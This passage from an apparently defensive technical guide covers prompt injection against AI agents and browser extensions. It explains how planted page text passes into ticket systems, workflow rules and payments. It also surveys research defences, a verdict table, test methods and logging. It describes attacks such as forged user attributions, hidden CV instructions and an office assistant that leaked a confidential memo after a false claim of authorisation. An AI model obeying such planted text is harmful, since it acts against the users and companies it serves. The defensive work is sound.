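This attack works even when the summarising model functions correctly. The model is meant to record what the user asked for, but by the time it receives the string, the code has erased the difference between the user's requests and planted instructions. This is why warning the model about planted instructions stopped only 13% to 25% of cases.

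The agent didn't always act on a false approval in the summary. In a live test of one product, pi, it ran the attacker's command in about half of the sessions with the false approval and in none of the otherwise identical sessions without it. In staged tests with a full context, the rate was roughly 20% to 40%. Most tests ran in a program Dabirsiaghi built, which used the products' real summarising prompts and message formats but had no approval step. A product that restricts commands separately would therefore be better protected.

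The best fix is to store the sender in its own field. Products that combine messages into a single text can at least neutralise imitation sender labels in outside text first. Dabirsiaghi also tested code that compares each statement the summary attributes to the user with what the user typed. The code caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

An agent that reads tickets has the same fault if its developer turns each ticket into a block of text with the author's name at the top, because the body can contain a line that looks like another colleague's comment. Keeping the author and body in separate fields prevents that forgery but not the original error, since the clerk's ticket really does have her name in the author field. The receiving agent should therefore treat every ticket body as outside text, whoever the author is.

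The source record can also travel between agents automatically. Wu and Gong's system, Distributed Sentinel, attaches a signed token to each message listing the source and its restrictions, and code running beside the receiving agent checks the token. On their own benchmark of 200 scenarios, the system had an F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.53 when tokens were not passed between agents.

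### A workflow rule that fires on a field or keyword

A workflow rule starts a process when a field matches a fixed value or contains a certain word. The text doesn't need to include an instruction, and the rule can't refuse as a model sometimes does. For example, if a rule closes an order whenever a ticket contains "cancelled", an honest supplier's sentence about cancelled deliveries could trigger it. A filter for planted instructions wouldn't catch that sentence, because it doesn't contain any.

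In a hypothetical case from OWASP, a chatbot's output goes unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension then shuts down for maintenance. Barracuda's examples include a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. If the employer's system invites everyone above a certain score to an interview, the applicant has in effect set the score that determines whether they are invited.

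Xu and colleagues ran such a chain through to its final action on a test server. In one example, a web page contained a note saying that related tasks should resume a workflow identified by a code. The summarising model kept the code but omitted that it came from a web page. In a later task, the agent treated the workflow as the user's own and posted a product review. With Mistral-7B as the summarising model, 18 of 20 malicious cases like this changed something on the server. A filter for risky words reduced that to 1 of 20, but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

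In these tests, an agent still had to decide to resume the workflow. A rule in a ticket system would skip that decision, so a copied code or keyword might be more likely to take effect, though the study doesn't test this.

The fix is to keep rules from acting on model-written text. Code or a person should set the fields that start a process, as the clerk does with the "reorder" menu. Keyword rules should skip any ticket body that the ticket system has marked as model-written. A ticket without that mark should be treated as having an unknown author if it came through a connection that other software can use. Whoever maintains the rules has to make these changes, and may not know about the clerk's extension.

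## Deciding when model output may start an automated process

If model output could never start an automated process, planted instructions couldn't start one through the model, but the clerk's company would lose much of the extension's benefit. Some of these processes carry little risk, such as moving a ticket to the right queue, where a mistake wastes a few seconds of a colleague's time. Whoever connects the extension to another system therefore has to decide which outputs may start which processes.

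### Four questions and three verdicts

The decision depends on four questions:

1. Did untrusted text influence the output? After the model has read a page, the answer is yes for everything it writes. If nobody kept a record, the answer should also be yes. The memory system that Xu and colleagues built likewise treats a missing source as unknown and a missing risk label as the highest risk.
2. What can the receiving process do? This includes everything that follows from it. A rule that only changes a ticket's status may set off a second rule that pays an invoice, so a reviewer has to follow the chain to its end.
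3. Can the company undo it? Someone can move a ticket back to its old queue, but nobody can unsend an e-mail to a supplier, and a payment comes back only if the recipient cooperates. Even a reversible change is permanent in practice if nobody notices it in time.
4. Can the developer reduce the output to a checked form? A checked form is a value that ordinary code can test completely, such as a choice from a fixed list, a number between two limits, a date, or true or false. A summary can't be one.

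| Untrusted influence? | What the process can do | Can the company undo it? | Form of the output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Anything the user may do | Either | Any | Run automatically, if it matches what the user asked for |
| Yes | Store, sort or display the output | Yes | Any | Run automatically |
| Yes | Change other records | Yes | Checked | Run automatically, under a cap |
| Yes | Change other records | Yes | Free text | Hold for approval |
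| Yes | Spend money, send messages or data, change an account, or anything else that is hard to reverse | No, or only partly | Checked | Hold for approval, with a second source for payments |
| Yes | The same | No, or only partly | Free text | Never trigger |

"Hold for approval" means the process waits until a person has seen the exact values and agreed to them. "Never trigger" means there should be no approval button. A person can still start the process by filling in a form, and can attach the summary for others to read, but no program may take instructions from the summary.

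Any of the three verdicts can apply to the clerk's ticket, depending on what the company's rules do with it. A rule that sorts tickets by category can run automatically. If the model chose "reorder", the resulting purchase request has to wait for the clerk's approval because it spends money, even though the category's form has been checked. A rule that has another agent read the ticket's body and order whatever the text requests shouldn't exist.

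Xu and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the user to confirm any action with a side effect, so the clerk would have to confirm every ticket. The table's rule is looser for changes that are easy to reverse, which is reasonable only if somebody checks them and reverses the wrong ones.

### Why free text may not start a consequential action

An extension's developer can look up what happens for each of five ticket categories, but can't list every request that a 2,000-character body might contain. The consequences of that text also depend on the program that reads it, which the developer may never have seen.

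Human approval doesn't solve this problem, because someone approving a paragraph that a program will act on would have to read the original page and also predict how the program will interpret the paragraph.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their principle about untrusted input to an agent's output as well as its tool calls, arguing that the output shouldn't be able to manipulate what a later agent does. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets a similar rule for individual fields. A ticket's body may contain copied page text if the ticket system treats it as inert. But if the field can trigger a bot, another agent or a webhook (an automatic message from one system to another), the text counts as untrusted input again at that point. Text that is acceptable in a comment can therefore be forbidden in an approval field.

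Barring outside text from every decision would be too strict. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only by searching, so it has to use the search results. Those results might also contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. Using the identifier fills in a detail of an action the user has already authorised, while following the request would add a new action.

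The paper's system, SARA, tries to enforce this difference in three steps:

1. It derives a contract from the user's request, listing the permitted effects and whom or what they may reach.
2. A model examines each tool result in isolation and records any action that the text proposes, including the exact values. SARA doesn't block the text, but it reviews later calls more strictly.
3. Before a reviewed call runs, SARA checks that the contract covers its goal, that earlier authorised steps led to it, and that every value in it has acceptable support.

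Repetition doesn't make a value acceptable if it first appeared in a proposed action. For example, an attacker's address shouldn't gain authority by appearing in three tickets.

On AgentDojo, SARA reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 15.79% to 0.06%. Across two benchmarks and two models, the highest rate with SARA was 0.63%. The attacks in these tests used four standard wordings, so the results are weak evidence of how SARA would perform against an attacker who has studied it and writes text to mislead its models.

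### Authorising each argument separately

A single tool call often contains both harmless and dangerous values, so the four questions apply to each value as well as to the whole call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to e-mail her boss a summary of a web page. The page has to influence the body of the e-mail but must not influence the recipient. A rule that applies only to the whole call must either block the e-mail or allow the page's content to determine the recipient.

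The PACT system assigns a role to each argument of a tool call. A target is where the action is directed, such as a recipient or an account, and content is the text that the action carries. Commands, credentials, settings that change a tool's behaviour and values that select an object have their own roles. PACT also records the sources of each value and gives a combined value the lowest trust level of its parts. Before a call runs, code compares each value's trust level with the minimum for its role. This check allows page text as content but rejects it as a target.

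In 17 test scenarios with correct labels, PACT made no mistakes. A simplified version of CaMeL that judged whole calls blocked all eight attacks but also six of the nine legitimate calls. The researchers then ran the full systems on AgentDojo, where PACT had to work out roles and sources by itself. Both defences stopped every attack with these three models:

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | With CaMeL | With PACT |
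|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT clearly preserved more useful work than CaMeL, but the evidence on security is weaker. There were only 27 attack tasks, and the reported percentages imply that one to three of them succeeded even without a defence. For two other Qwen models, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether PACT stopped every attack. These models are also well behind current ones, which might lose more or fewer tasks.

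PACT's main weakness is its automatic labelling, which assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly on 20 real tools. The clerk's developer can avoid most of this problem by assigning the roles by hand, which takes a minute because `create_ticket` has only a few values. The supplier's address is a target, the category controls what happens next, and the body is content.

### When a trusted value is still the wrong one

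A value can come from a trusted source and still not be what the user wanted. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary sent to her manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on sources accepts the address because the directory is trusted.

INTENTFLOW also compares the value the agent chose with the user's request. It uses a directory of aliases to translate "my manager" into an address, which the agent's value must match. In 50 tests where a wrong value came from trusted material, a check on sources alone let all 50 calls run, while INTENTFLOW blocked them all. A check that required every value to appear word for word in the request also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had written a name instead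 of an address.

In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) also derive what is permitted from the user's request, but they compare it with where each value came from. Ameur and colleagues point out that such a check might accept the legal team's address if the request permits any address from the directory, though they didn't test this.

INTENTFLOW's results on free text support the strictest row of the table. In its main test, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded, and all 24 were among the 32 that targeted content fields, such as subjects, descriptions and file contents. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, paths and similar values succeeded. The text reached only people and places the user had approved, but if one of those places starts a process from the text, an attacker can trigger it without changing the recipient.

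These tests were synthetic, and the researchers supplied the correct intent and the correct labels for hostile documents. When their software had to infer the roles of arguments, it missed 25.9% of the arguments that decide whom or what a call reaches. INTENTFLOW also accepts any fragment of the user's request as a match, so if the user wrote `manager@company.com`, the different address `ager@company.com` would pass.

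Source checks are harder to apply to text that a model has changed. According to *AGATE* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, rewritten values and legitimate reuse of content are both difficult cases. Code can compare two addresses reliably, but it can't easily trace a summary to specific sentences on a page. This is another reason to base automated actions on short, exact values.

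### Permission to start the action at all

An action can be wrong even if every value in the call is acceptable. For example, a planted review could get the clerk's extension to file the same harmless ticket 40 times when she asked for only one. Each ticket would have a valid category and a correct supplier.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, therefore checks permission to start an action separately from the action's values. Each permission names the operation and sets limits such as an expiry time and a number of retries. Before anything runs, code records the exact action, checks its fields and effects, and consumes the permission. If someone changes the action after the check, its digital fingerprint no longer matches and the call fails.

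In 400 test episodes with coding agents, CXI let no unauthorised action run, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 others the software couldn't read the agent's proposal, in 61 the proposal wasn't authorised, and in 35 the action ran but didn't accomplish the task. A company that adopts such a system should expect it to block some legitimate work.

The clerk's extension needs only a small part of this. When she types "summarise this page and file it", the background script can create a permission to file one ticket and delete that permission when the ticket tool uses it. The ticket system can enforce the same limit by issuing a single-use token.

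### What a checked form can and can't guarantee

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) adds type checks to the dual-model pattern. The quarantined model may pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the privileged model, which uses them to decide what to do. The design also limits the length of lists, because an attacker could otherwise spell out a message in a long series of permitted values.

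Their shopping agent shows how much information can get through. For each product review, the quarantined model returns two scores from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent uses the median of each score, so one planted review has little effect unless there are very few others. An attacker who can post dozens of reviews could still move the median, but could do that just by writing ordinary false praise.

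Their calendar agent shows how free text can get around the restriction. The privileged model receives only permitted time slots from an e-mail, while code copies a free-text description of the meeting into the calendar without that model reading it. This protects the privileged model, but another agent that later reads the calendar might follow an instruction in the description.

A model provider can often guarantee the form of an answer by preventing the model from generating output in any other form. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark for checking factual claims, uses this method to make models choose one of three verdicts. Every answer is then valid in form but may still be wrong, and a model that guessed at random would be right only a third of the time.

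Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false or misleading inputs from the attacks they try to stop. For a payment, such inputs may be the main danger. The check digits in an international bank account number catch typing errors, but an attacker's own account number passes the check. Similarly, an order for 500 units passes a limit of 1,000 even if the clerk needs only 50. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same weakness in a system that screens job applications, where a planted instruction could make the model report more years of experience than the applicant has.

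A payment therefore needs a second source that the page's author can't influence. The company can take the account number from its own supplier records and the amount from its purchase order, and wait to pay until the warehouse has recorded the delivery. A second page on the supplier's site doesn't count, nor does a call to a phone number from the first page. Since the company's own records may also be out of date or wrong, a change to an account number should require a call to a phone number the company already had.

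Numeric limits are still useful if the developer bases them on the loss the company can accept. If the extension can never order more than 50 units, a false number can't cost the company more than the price of 50 units.

### Controls in the receiving system

People who maintain workflow rules usually can't change the extension, and might not trust its checks even if they could. They can protect their own system in several ways.

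The first is to give the extension its own account instead of the clerk's login. Whoever maintains the rules can then exclude that account from every rule and later include it in one rule at a time.

New tickets from that account can also arrive as drafts, which don't trigger rules until a person publishes them. This helps only if no rule runs on every ticket change, drafts included, and if people don't publish drafts in bulk.

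The ticket's source record should also name who set each field, and it has to travel with the text. An export to a spreadsheet or a notification by e-mail may drop it, in which case the next system should treat the text as untrusted. The ticket system can then apply the table with a short function:

```js
function verdict(rule, ticket) {
  const untrusted = rule.fields.some(
    (field) => ticket.set_by?.[field] !== "person"
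  );
  if (!untrusted || rule.onlyFiles) return "run";

  const freeText = rule.fields.includes("body");
  if (rule.canUndo) return freeText ? "hold" : "run";
  return freeText ? "never" : "hold";
}
```

The first statement checks who set the fields that the rule reads. If the record doesn't name a person for every field, the function treats the input as untrusted. A rule can run if it reads only fields set by a person or if it only files tickets. For all other rules, the verdict depends on whether the company can undo the action and whether the rule reads the body. Someone has to set `onlyFiles` and `canUndo` by hand after following the chain of rules to its end, and review both settings when anyone adds a rule.

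The function relies on the ticket system having checked the other fields. The ticket system should return an error for a category that isn't on the list or a quantity above the limit, even if the extension was supposed to prevent them.

A cap on how often a rule may act should apply to the rule as a whole, not to each user or ticket. When the rule reaches its cap, it should stop until a person has reviewed what it did. The counter should increase before the action runs. Otherwise, a process that keeps timing out could place the same order repeatedly without reaching its cap. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, an attempt that the system has allowed uses up quota even if nobody knows whether it succeeded.

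A delay gives people time to cancel. If a purchase request waits 30 minutes, the clerk can stop it, provided the system has notified her and she is at work. Requests made at night should wait until the next morning.

The system has to store the old value of every field it changes and group the changes from each ticket so that a person can undo them together. Once a message has left the company, a person can only send a correction.

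### Estimating the harm with invented figures

A rough calculation with invented figures can show which control matters most. Suppose the clerk's company makes 20,000 page summaries a month and files them as tickets. One page in 10,000 is hostile, and 5% of hostile pages start an unwanted process. Each time, the process cancels all 400 open orders with a supplier.

The number of unwanted actions a year is

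*N* × *h* × *s* × min(*a*, *c*) × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of summaries a year, *h* the share of hostile pages, *s* the attack success rate, *a* the number of actions that one incident starts, *c* the cap, and *d* the share of incidents that an approver catches.

| Step | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20,000 × 12 | 240,000 |
| Summaries of hostile pages | 240,000 ÷ 10,000 | 24 |
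| Incidents | 24 × 5% | 1.2 |
| Cancelled orders, no controls | 1.2 × 400 | 480 |
| Cancelled orders, cap of five | 1.2 × 5 | 6 |
| Cancelled orders, cap of five and approval that catches 80% | 6 × 20% | 1.2 |

The cap reduces the harm by a factor of 80, and approval reduces it by a factor of five. The cap is also more dependable, because the company chooses it, whereas the 80% is a guess about how carefully people read. The hostile share and the success rate are guesses too. If 90% of attacks succeeded instead of 5%, there would be 8,640 cancelled orders a year without controls and 108 with the cap alone.

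The cap achieves this only if the rule stays stopped after reaching it. A rule that cancels five orders and then resumes each hour would cancel all 400 in 80 hours.

The harm also comes in occasional incidents, which the average doesn't show. With both controls, an incident gets past the approver about once every four years and cancels five orders. In most years no incident gets past, so a company can easily conclude that the controls are unnecessary.

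### One hostile page with many readers

The estimate treats every summary as a separate draw from a large pool of pages, but employees of one company often read the same pages. Suppose someone plants a review on a popular supplier's page, and 300 employees summarise it in one morning. At a success rate of 5%, that causes 15 incidents and 6,000 cancelled orders, more than the estimate predicts over 12 years.

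The attack may not succeed or fail independently for each reader either. All 300 summaries come from the same text and probably the same model, and in Gibney's test one altered e-mail misled the summariser ten times out of ten. If the planted review works for one employee, it may work for nearly all of them. The worst case is 300 incidents and, if enough orders are open, 120,000 cancellations.

If the figure of one in 10,000 counts every reading of a page, the long-run average can still be correct. But a company that plans for an average of 480 cancelled orders a year won't be prepared for thousands in one morning. If the figure counts each page only once, it will probably be too low, because an attacker has good reason to choose a page that many people read.

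The cap has to cover the whole rule, because a cap of five orders per ticket would still allow 75 cancellations from 15 tickets, or 1,500 from 300. A shared cap allows five in total. Someone asked to approve 300 nearly identical requests may notice that something is wrong, or may approve them all out of habit. The system can help by grouping requests from the same page and showing how many there are.

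### What can still run by itself

It is fair to object that automation loses its point if a person has to approve everything. Under the table, though, most of the clerk's work needs no approval. These steps can run automatically:

- filing a summary as plain text under "quote", "delivery", "complaint" or "other", as long as no rule does anything consequential with those categories
- sorting the queue, suggesting a priority and linking tickets that look like duplicates
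- setting a reminder for the clerk, with fixed wording and a link to the ticket
- filling in a purchase request and saving it as a draft

The reminder needs fixed wording because even an internal message can do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use an assistant to ask a coworker to approve something or ignore a security alert.

The clerk can also approve an order in advance, such as one for 50 units from a particular supplier if the price falls below €9 before the end of the month. The page then supplies only the price, and the extension may use the approval once. A false price could trigger the order too early, but the order would state her maximum price, so the supplier couldn't charge more without her agreement. Xu and colleagues allow for such confirmations, with an expiry date and a limit on the amount.

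Some tasks need a step that nobody planned. For example, an agent that has to attach a file may first have to search the user's drive for it. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that refusing every unplanned step would leave such tasks unfinished. Its system instead requests the missing permission and still checks the values each time the agent uses that permission.

Asking the user about unclear requests can help a system complete many legitimate requests that it would otherwise fail. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, INTENTFLOW often couldn't work out which web address a request referred to, and it completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. When it could ask the user about unclear cases, it completed 28. The researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly, so results with real users would probably be worse.

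The company has to give up overnight processes that act on whatever text a page contains. An agent that carries out the requests in new tickets can't safely do so when the text came from a supplier's page. It can prepare the work overnight, and a person can decide in the morning what to send.

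## Testing whether the boundaries hold

The clerk's extension now has a sender check, one narrow tool, a rule for reorder tickets and a ticket system that marks model-written text. A bug in any of these could go unnoticed for months, because honest suppliers never trigger it.

The first tests below need no model, are quick to run, and give the same result every time, so the developer should run them and fix any problems before testing with a real model. These tests should all use a test copy of the ticket system and a test supplier whose address belongs to the company.

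### Comparing the code with the flow list

The reviewer first reads the manifest and matches each permission to a row in the flow list, then finds every place where a message or setting can enter the extension. These include the `onMessage` and `onMessageExternal` listeners, anything the side panel reads from its URL, and any server the extension runs on the user's computer. Claude in Chrome had a fault in its panel URL, and BrowserOS had one in its local server.

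A handler with no matching row is either leftover code, which the developer should delete, or a flow that nobody has considered. If a row has no matching handler, the row may be out of date, or the text may cross the boundary by a route the reviewer hasn't found.

### Sending messages from the wrong sender

Each handler should then receive a message from every sender that isn't allowed to use it. For the handler that starts tasks, the test could look like this:

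```js
const message = { type: "instruction", text: "test" };
const wrongSenders = [
  { origin: "https://supplier.example", url: "https://supplier.example/" },
  { origin: "https://vendor.example", url: "https://vendor.example/" },
  { origin: ownOrigin, url: chrome.runtime.getURL("settings.html") },
  {}
];

for (const sender of wrongSenders) handleInstruction(message, sender);
assert(tasksStarted === 0);

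handleInstruction(message, { origin: ownOrigin, url: panelUrl });
assert(tasksStarted === 1);
```

The list contains four senders that may not start a task: a supplier's page, the vendor's website, the extension's own settings page and a sender with no details. The last two lines send the same message from the real panel, because a handler that ignores every message would otherwise pass the test.

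This test uses made-up sender details, whereas in normal use the browser supplies them. The tester should therefore repeat it in a real browser, with a content script on a test page and a second, harmless extension. The storage and approval handlers need similar tests. A content script that requests the model provider key should get an error, and an approval that arrives twice should work only once.

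A message that never arrives also starts no task, so the tester has to confirm that the handler received and refused it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records such delivery failures separately from attacks that the agent resisted. It evaluates automated attack tools on 46 attack scenarios in ten working agent applications. It uses the application's records to determine whether an attack succeeded, because an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't. For the clerk's extension, the tester would count the tickets in the ticket system.

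### Replacing the model with a stub

A stub is a small piece of code that stands in for another part of a program during a test. Here it replaces the model and returns the most harmful tool calls the tester can think of. The test shows which of these calls the enforcement code would allow if the model refused none of them.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES this way, with a stub that took over once a planted instruction had reached the model. The clerk's developer can skip the planted text and have the stub return its calls immediately, so an attack can't fail only because its text never arrived.

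The table shows what would happen if the developer had installed the `decide` function for reorder tickets but forgotten the other checks. In every row, the clerk has not selected "reorder".

| The stub's call | `decide` alone | With all checks |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket in the category "reorder" | Ask | Ask |
| A ticket in the category "Reorder", with a capital R | Run | Block |
| A "quote" ticket with an added contact address | Run | Block |
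| A "quote" ticket with a body of 2,001 characters | Run | Block |
| A second "quote" ticket for the same request | Run | Block |
| A tool that doesn't exist | Block | Block |
| One valid "quote" ticket with a false summary | Run | Run |

The capital R is the most serious of these. `decide` checks for the exact word "reorder", so it treats "Reorder" as a harmless category. If the ticket system ignores capitals, that ticket places an order. Checking each call against the tool's definition first would stop it, because "Reorder" isn't one of the five listed categories. The same check would reject the extra address and the long body, and the single-use permission stops the second ticket.

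"Ask" should stay separate from "block" in the results, because a prompt stops a harmful call only if the user refuses it.

The enforcement code can't distinguish a false summary from a true one, so the last row describes a remaining risk that the developer has to document, not a bug.

In a stub test, any call that runs when it shouldn't is a bug to fix, however unlikely a real model is to make that call. The test doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed.

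### Following marker text into other systems

The stub tests the extension up to the point where it sends the ticket. To find out where page text goes after that, the tester can put harmless marker text in a test page and search for it in every system the text might reach.

A random code such as `mk-7f3a-9c2e` is easy to search for, but a summary may leave it out, so the page should also contain an invented fact, such as a delivery in "Veltrin crates", and an unusual number, such as 48,317 units. The title, the visible text, the hidden text and a customer review should each have different markers, so that a marker found in a ticket shows which part of the page it came from.

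After the clerk's request has run, the tester searches the following:

- the ticket's body and its other fields
- e-mail notifications, exports and spreadsheets made from the ticket
- purchase requests and anything else sent outside the company
- the notes and logs of any agent that reads tickets
- the extension's storage and the content script's messages

Testers should repeat the search the next day, because some processes run only at night. The markers should appear in the ticket's body. A marker in a contact address, an outgoing order, or a copy of the ticket that has lost its source record is a fault. A second set of markers, in a private page open in another tab, tests the opposite direction and shouldn't appear anywhere else.

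Each run has to start from the same state, or an old ticket may reintroduce markers from the previous run. Zhou and colleagues restore the application's data between runs. In their banking scenario, they also plant the attack before recording the starting list of transactions, so their own preparations don't count as the agent's actions.

If no marker turns up, the text may still have got through in other words.

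### Running attacks and ordinary tasks with the real model

Tests with the real model show how often planted text works. Chrome for Developers suggests Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates attacks and adapts them to the agent's replies.

Zhou and colleagues ran the testing tool Promptfoo once against each of two applications. Letta Code, a coding agent, kept its secret key through all ten messages. Clawith, an office assistant, refused three times to pass on a confidential memo, accepted an invented claim of authorisation in the fourth message and disclosed the memo after the fifth. A test that stopped after four messages would have recorded no leak. The researchers say a failed attack shows only that the tool didn't succeed under these conditions, not that the agent is secure.

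The same test should include ordinary tasks, because an extension that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of zero. For the clerk, these should include genuine reorders and pages that look suspicious but are harmless, such as one that asks customers to mark repeat purchases as reorders. The tester should count completed tasks and approval prompts.

The comparison also needs a run without attacks. In WebMCP tests by Lee, Chang and colleagues, agents completed 61 of 80 tasks with no attack, 66 under attack without a defence, and 56 under attack with one. The malicious tools had names that suited the task, and in the checkout scenario they led the agent through more of the steps than it would otherwise have completed. Agents with the defence completed ten fewer tasks than undefended agents under attack, but only five fewer than agents in the run without attacks, a gap small enough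 to be chance.

### How much a small result can show

If an attack's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

The chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts is 5% when the true success rate, *p*, is about 3%. A tester who sees none in 100 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 3%. For other numbers of attempts, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

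When some attacks succeed, the estimated success rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one. For 2 successes in 80 attempts, the range is roughly 0.3% to 8.7%. If the true rate were 0.3%, two or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.7%, two or fewer would occur about as often.

| Successes | True rates compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Up to 63% |
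| 0 of 100 | Up to 3.0% |
| 0 of 299 | Up to 1.0% |
| 2 of 80 | 0.3% to 8.7% |

In the rows with no successes, the whole 5% error probability is assigned to the upper limit. Splitting it between a lower and an upper limit, as in the last row, would raise the upper limit for 0 of 100 to 3.6%.

Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent that can reach financial or communication accounts. Showing a rate below that takes 299 attempts with no successful attack. The first row matters for closed products such as Comet. Wang and colleagues had to operate Comet by hand, so they tested each pair of sites only three times. A result of 0 of 3 for one pair is almost no evidence that the boundary holds.

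These limits assume that attempts are independent. Anthropic recorded no successes in 1,100 browser attempts in auto mode, which would put the true success rate below 0.3%, but the attempts came from only 110 environments. If the ten attempts in each environment tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 2.7%. Similarly, summarising one test page 100 times gives good evidence about that page but little about others.

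A confidence limit applies only to the kind of attack tested, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Wang and colleagues had another model study the failures of their planted text and rewrite it. Success rates against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 on imitation Reddit pages then rose from 3–42% to 31–73%. The WebMCP inspection had stopped every fixed attack through tool descriptions, but it let most of the adapted ones through.

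The same count can also come from different faults. Two of the WebMCP defences each let through 2 of 80 attacks in tool results, but not the same two. A tester should read the log of every successful attack before deciding what to repair.

### What the benchmarks measure and miss

Public benchmarks save work and allow comparisons between products, but each covers only part of the problem. The descriptions of WASP and SOPBench below draw on a comparison by Zverev and colleagues. They built MicroNet to fill the gaps they list, so their categories favour it.

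| Benchmark | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Whether an agent completes ordinary tasks on copies of real sites | Attacks, unless the tester adds them |
| WASP | Leaks and unauthorised actions caused by text that other users post | Malicious site owners, false data, ordinary tasks that span several sites |
| SOPBench | Leaks from one site to another | Leaks within a site, unauthorised actions, false data |

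Because SOPBench counts only exact copies as leaks, an agent that paraphrased a private message into a public comment would also pass.

All three benchmarks start from what is on a web page, so they don't test forged messages to the background script. The comparison also has no category for a receiving system that acts by itself after the agent has finished. An extension could do well on every benchmark and still file the ticket that triggers an unwanted order, so the clerk's developer needs the stub and marker tests.

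### Tracing an action back to a page

When an unwanted order goes out, someone has to find the page that caused it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that searches an agent's logs afterward for connections between pages and the orders they caused.

NeuroTaint records where each piece of outside text entered and keeps that record when the agent stores the text and retrieves it in a later session. It then checks the details of each consequential tool call for traces of the outside text (a marker code, shared wording or similar meaning), first against the whole source and then against short sections of it. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would have made the same call if the outside text had been neutral.

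The researchers tested it on 400 scenarios. In half of them, outside text was meant to influence the action.

| How the text influenced the action | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A marker code copied exactly | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| The same meaning in other words | 85 | 75 |
| A small part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Only the agent's decision changed | 40 | 37 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 connections, a recall of 0.935. It also raised 16 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.921. FIDES, an older system that mainly checks whether a path exists from an outside source to the action, had a recall of 0.540 and a precision of 0.505.

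NeuroTaint wrongly reported all 14 scenarios in which an action resembled the outside text without being based on it. This matters for the clerk because two suppliers of the same product have similar pages, so NeuroTaint might attribute an action to the wrong one.

The main results come from agents running gpt-4.1-mini, an old model. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stopped some attacks before any harmful action. The scoring still counts these attacks as missed, so the figure doesn't show how well NeuroTaint traces attacks that succeed on newer models.

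It would also make a poor alarm for the clerk's extension, because page text is supposed to reach every ticket, so nearly every report would be correct but useless. It is better suited to investigating an incident, when someone already has a suspicious order and a short list of pages.

### What to log

NeuroTaint needs a complete log, and so does a person doing the same work by hand. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also names provenance logging as one of four priorities for managing the tools that web pages offer. The clerk's extension and the ticket system should record the following:

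| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| A request number that stays with the ticket and every action that follows | It connects an order to the clerk's original request |
| The address of each page, the time and the exact text the model received | The page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks |
| The versions of the extension and its rules, and the model that answered | A provider may have substituted another model |
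| The tool call as the model wrote it, and the call that ran | A difference between them points to the enforcement code |
| The verdict, the text of any approval prompt and the clerk's answer | It shows what she agreed to |
| The workflow rule that fired, the fields it read and what it did | The extension can't record this part |

This log contains private text and possibly planted instructions, so access to it should be limited, and any agent that reads it has to treat it as untrusted. The company can test the log by giving a colleague one test order and asking them to use the log to find the page it came from. If they can't, the log is missing a record that connects the page to the order.

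Chrome for Developers recommends combining live alerts with later log analysis. A blocked tool call is a useful trigger for an alert because `create_ticket` is the only tool the model has, so a request for any other is unusual.

### When to test again

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool | All of them, with new worst-case calls for the stub |
| A new trusted site | The comparison with the flow list, the wrong-sender tests and the marker search |
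| A new model | The attacks and ordinary tasks with the real model |
| A new rule in a receiving system | The marker search, followed through to the last action |

The stub test doesn't use the real model, so a model change doesn't affect it. But the provider may change the model without telling the developer, so the tests that use the real model should also run on a fixed schedule.

New workflow rules are the easiest change to miss. The company can catch them by automatically filing a marked test ticket in each category every night. If anything beyond filing happens to the "complaint" test ticket, the developer gets an alert the next morning.
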